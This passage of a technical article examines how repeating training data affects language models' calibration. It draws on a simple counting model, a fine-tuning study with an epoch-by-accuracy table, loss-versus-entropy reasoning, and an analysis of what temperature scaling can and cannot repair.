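Miao and Kearns also used a much simpler model that predicts each item from the one before it. They trained it on lists of six facts about a film: an actor, a co-star, the title, the director, the genre and the year. The probability that item b follows item a is

P(b after a) = count(a, b) / count(a)

Suppose a director's name is followed by "drama" three times and "comedy" once in the training data, giving probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. If every example is repeated once, the counts become 6 and 2 and the probabilities stay the same. If only the comedy example is repeated, the counts become 3 and 2 and the probabilities change to 0.6 and 0.4.

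In an experiment by Miao and Kearns, repeating about 6% of the examples raised miscalibration and in some cases halved the hallucination rate. As they repeated more of the data, miscalibration returned towards its original level, because a nearly uniform increase in the examples' counts has little effect on their ratios.

Repeating every example equally often does not change a neural network's average training loss either, since each example keeps the same weight in the average. The counting model reaches the minimum of that loss in one pass, but a network moves towards it in small steps, so each further pass brings it closer to memorising the examples. Uniform repetition therefore does harm by making the network fit the repeated examples more closely, not by changing their relative frequencies.

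The counting model also shows that a single pass doesn't guarantee calibration. If an actor appears in only one film, the model gives that film's co-star a probability of 1 after seeing the film once. It has no learning rate to limit how much it learns from a single example.

### Accuracy improves while the loss overfits

Fine-tuning often repeats data far more than pretraining does. Olmo 3 was trained for two epochs in one stage of fine-tuning, DeepSeek-R1 for two or three, and LIMO, a model trained on a small set of carefully chosen reasoning examples, for 15. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) tested whether so much repetition is useful.

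They fine-tuned three base models on long written solutions to problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects. Every run in the table made 51,200 updates, each on one example, so more epochs meant fewer distinct examples. The table gives average accuracy on two sets of competition mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions. The last column shows how often Olmo 3's most probable token matched the training text.

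| Epochs | Distinct examples | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B | Olmo 3, training tokens correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% | 75.7% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% | 84.1% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% | 92.2% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% | 98.0% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% | 100% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% | 100% |

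Olmo 3 more than doubled its accuracy even though it trained on far fewer distinct examples. Kopiczko and colleagues had chosen the learning rate that worked best for a single epoch, so the comparison was not biased towards repetition. The models stopped improving once they had almost memorised the training text, and the two Qwen models later got worse.

Olmo 3 also showed the usual signs of overfitting. With more epochs, training loss approached zero and loss on held-out solutions rose substantially. The entropy of its predictions fell, meaning that they spread probability less widely over the possible tokens.

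This looks like the split between error and log loss in the image classifiers, but the measurements differ. Guo and colleagues measured error and log loss on the same test images. Kopiczko and colleagues measured loss on solutions written by other models, and accuracy on separate problems that the model could solve in its own way. A model can get worse at predicting another model's wording and still improve at reaching the right answer.

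Accuracy also rose partly because the models finished more of their answers. Models trained for one epoch finished only 24% of their answers within the 30,000-token limit, while those trained for 32 epochs finished about 89%. Unfinished answers count as wrong. Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones, which also suggests that the models were mainly learning how to work through and finish a long solution. Kopiczko and colleagues think fine-tuning may bring out abilities the base model already has, but they regard the benefit of repetition as unexplained.

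### What loss and entropy reveal about calibration

Kopiczko and colleagues did not report ECE, but their loss and entropy curves contain information about calibration. A model's entropy is the log loss it would have on average if its probabilities were correct. A fully calibrated model's average log loss therefore equals its average entropy, as *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* shows.

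For example, a model that gives two outcomes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.33. If its first choice is right 90% of the time, its average log loss is also 0.33. If its first choice is right only 70% of the time, the loss is 0.76. The difference of 0.43 reflects its overconfidence.

The same difference indicates which way temperature scaling should go. Dividing the logits by a temperature T is the same as multiplying them by β = 1/T. At T = 1, the slope of the average log loss with respect to β is

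slope = average log loss − average entropy

If the loss is higher than the entropy, the slope is positive, so making β slightly smaller lowers the loss. The loss has only one minimum in β, so the best temperature must be above 1.

In Kopiczko and colleagues' experiment, loss on held-out solutions rose with the number of epochs while entropy fell, so the difference between them grew. Unless the models were clearly underconfident after the first epoch, they must have become overconfident about the next token in those solutions. This is strong evidence that many epochs of fine-tuning on a small dataset can harm calibration, although runs with more epochs also had less varied data.

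### The same split in repeated pretraining

Pretraining on repeated data can also raise a model's validation loss before it harms benchmark results. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), an ordinary left-to-right model with a billion parameters trained for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion distinct tokens. Its results on multiple-choice benchmarks kept improving after its validation loss had started to rise.

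The paper's explanation is that such a benchmark compares the losses of several possible answers, so only the differences between them matter. Suppose the correct answer's loss rises from 2.0 to 3.0 during training, while the wrong answer's loss rises from 2.5 to 4.5. The model has become worse at predicting the correct answer's text, but the difference between the two losses has grown from 0.5 to 1.5. If the two answers are compared only with each other, the probability of the correct one has risen from 0.62 to 0.82. In the billion-parameter model, the average difference between the losses of correct and incorrect answers kept growing during training.

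The paper suggests that repeated exposure may have made the model too confident about some text, which would raise its loss wherever that confidence was misplaced. This is plausible, but comparing losses does not measure calibration, because a larger difference in loss between the answers could come from better knowledge, larger logits or both.

The improvement does not last. In an experiment from *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025), the validation loss of a left-to-right model began to rise after about 10,000 updates, and its scores on two benchmarks began to fall after about 30,000. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on mathematical text, accuracy peaked at around 50 epochs and then dropped sharply.

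The image classifiers' error rate, by contrast, was still falling, or at least not rising, when training ended. Overconfidence alone can't explain the language models' drop in accuracy, so at that stage they must also have become worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

### How to measure calibration across pretraining epochs

No published study seems to have measured next-token ECE, or the best-fitting temperature, as a language model makes repeated passes over its pretraining data. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* applied the necessary methods to finished base models, using 96 recent web texts with about 90,000 next-token predictions per model. ECE was 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points for ten Pythia models and 0.6 to 1.3 points for seven Qwen2.5 models.

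Part of this is sampling noise. With that many predictions in 15 bins, even a perfectly calibrated model could have an average measured ECE of up to about 0.4 points, and somewhat more because predictions within the same text are correlated.

Temperature scaling alone reduced log loss by less than 0.05% for all 45 models tested. If repetition caused substantial overconfidence, the reduction should be much larger after many epochs.

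To test this, researchers could train the same model for different numbers of epochs, with a control run on fresh text for each. Both runs in a pair would need the same number of updates and the same learning-rate schedule. Each number of epochs would need its own run, because Chai and Xiong found that checkpoints from the middle of a longer run can be misleading. The researchers would then compare log loss, entropy, ECE and the best temperature on text that none of the models had trained on.

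The log loss that remains after temperature scaling would be particularly informative. It could help explain the rising part of the U-shaped loss curve:

- If the model is mainly becoming overconfident, the best temperature should rise, and temperature scaling should remove most of the increase in loss.
- If it is mainly losing information about the next token, the best temperature should stay close to 1, and the loss should rise even after scaling.

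A single temperature could still miss errors that affect only some tokens. In the 45 base models, a correction with a separate scale and offset for every token reduced log loss by up to about 0.3%, several times the largest reduction from temperature scaling. The measurement should therefore include a more flexible correction. It should also be done separately for the types of text that the model has seen most often.

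### Can temperature scaling repair the model?

Temperature scaling could remove the part of the damage that is overconfidence across all predictions. *Post-Hoc Reversal* (2024) recommends it for multi-epoch training of language models, along with averaging the predictions or weights of several models. Developers would apply these corrections to each candidate model before choosing one. A model from a later epoch may then be the best, as with the early-stopping rule that Berta and colleagues propose for image classifiers.

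A network that has memorised its data may no longer distinguish clear cases from ambiguous ones. Suppose half of all contexts allow only one next token and the other half allow two equally likely ones. A network that has memorised one continuation for each context gives its first choice a probability of 0.99 in both cases. It is always right in the clear cases and right half the time in the ambiguous ones, so its accuracy is 75%. A temperature of 4.2 lowers its confidence to 0.75 in every context.

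| Predictions | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 in every context | 0.24 | 1.16 |
| After temperature scaling, 0.75 in every context | 0 | 0.56 |
| True probabilities, 1 or 0.5 | 0 | 0.35 |

Temperature scaling corrects the ECE but removes only about three quarters of the excess log loss. The rest comes from information that the network's probabilities no longer contain. A low ECE after scaling is therefore not proof that the model has recovered.

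*On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) studies this problem in classifiers that fit their training data perfectly. Temperature scaling worked less well as the classes overlapped more, in theory and in experiments with artificial data and noisy labels. Language has a lot of this overlap. The result may apply to Olmo 3 after 32 epochs of fine-tuning, when it predicted every training token correctly, but it hardly applies to a base model that has seen most of its text once or twice.

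*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that some language models put nearly all their probability on a single answer when tested on scientific questions. It argues that temperature scaling can't fix this because the remaining differences between logits are mostly noise, and it gives this as a reason for not testing other temperatures. A high temperature could still lower average confidence to match average accuracy, as in the example above, but it couldn't show which answers deserve more confidence than others.

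How much of this information survives repeated fine-tuning seems to depend on how confidence is measured. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) evaluated several measures by how well they separated good answers from bad ones. The average probability of the tokens in an answer did about as well after the full course of fine-tuning as after one epoch, both in translation between English and Afrikaans and in answering questions about a text. Other measures changed considerably from one epoch to the next. Recalibration can use token probabilities if they still separate good answers from bad ones.

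The best temperature also depends on the data. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) notes that a temperature fitted on one dataset often works poorly on another. This would be a particular problem for a model that had seen some sources many more times than others. If it were overconfident about code but well calibrated on web pages, a temperature fitted on both would leave it overconfident about code and make it underconfident about web pages.

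A temperature that corrects a language model's next-token probabilities does not necessarily correct its confidence in whole answers. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) notes that in text generation, users mostly set the temperature by hand to make the output more or less varied.

A higher temperature also makes unsuitable tokens more likely at every step, and one bad token can make a long answer invalid. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) found that gpt-oss-20b and the Llama 3.2 models already produced fewer valid outputs at a temperature of 1.5. Fine-tuning gave a better combination of valid outputs and correct probabilities than any temperature. Unlike temperature scaling, fine-tuning can change how a model ranks the possible tokens. For the materials model that Uzunoglu and colleagues trained for five epochs, a higher temperature might therefore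 reduce overconfidence but also produce more malformed formulas.
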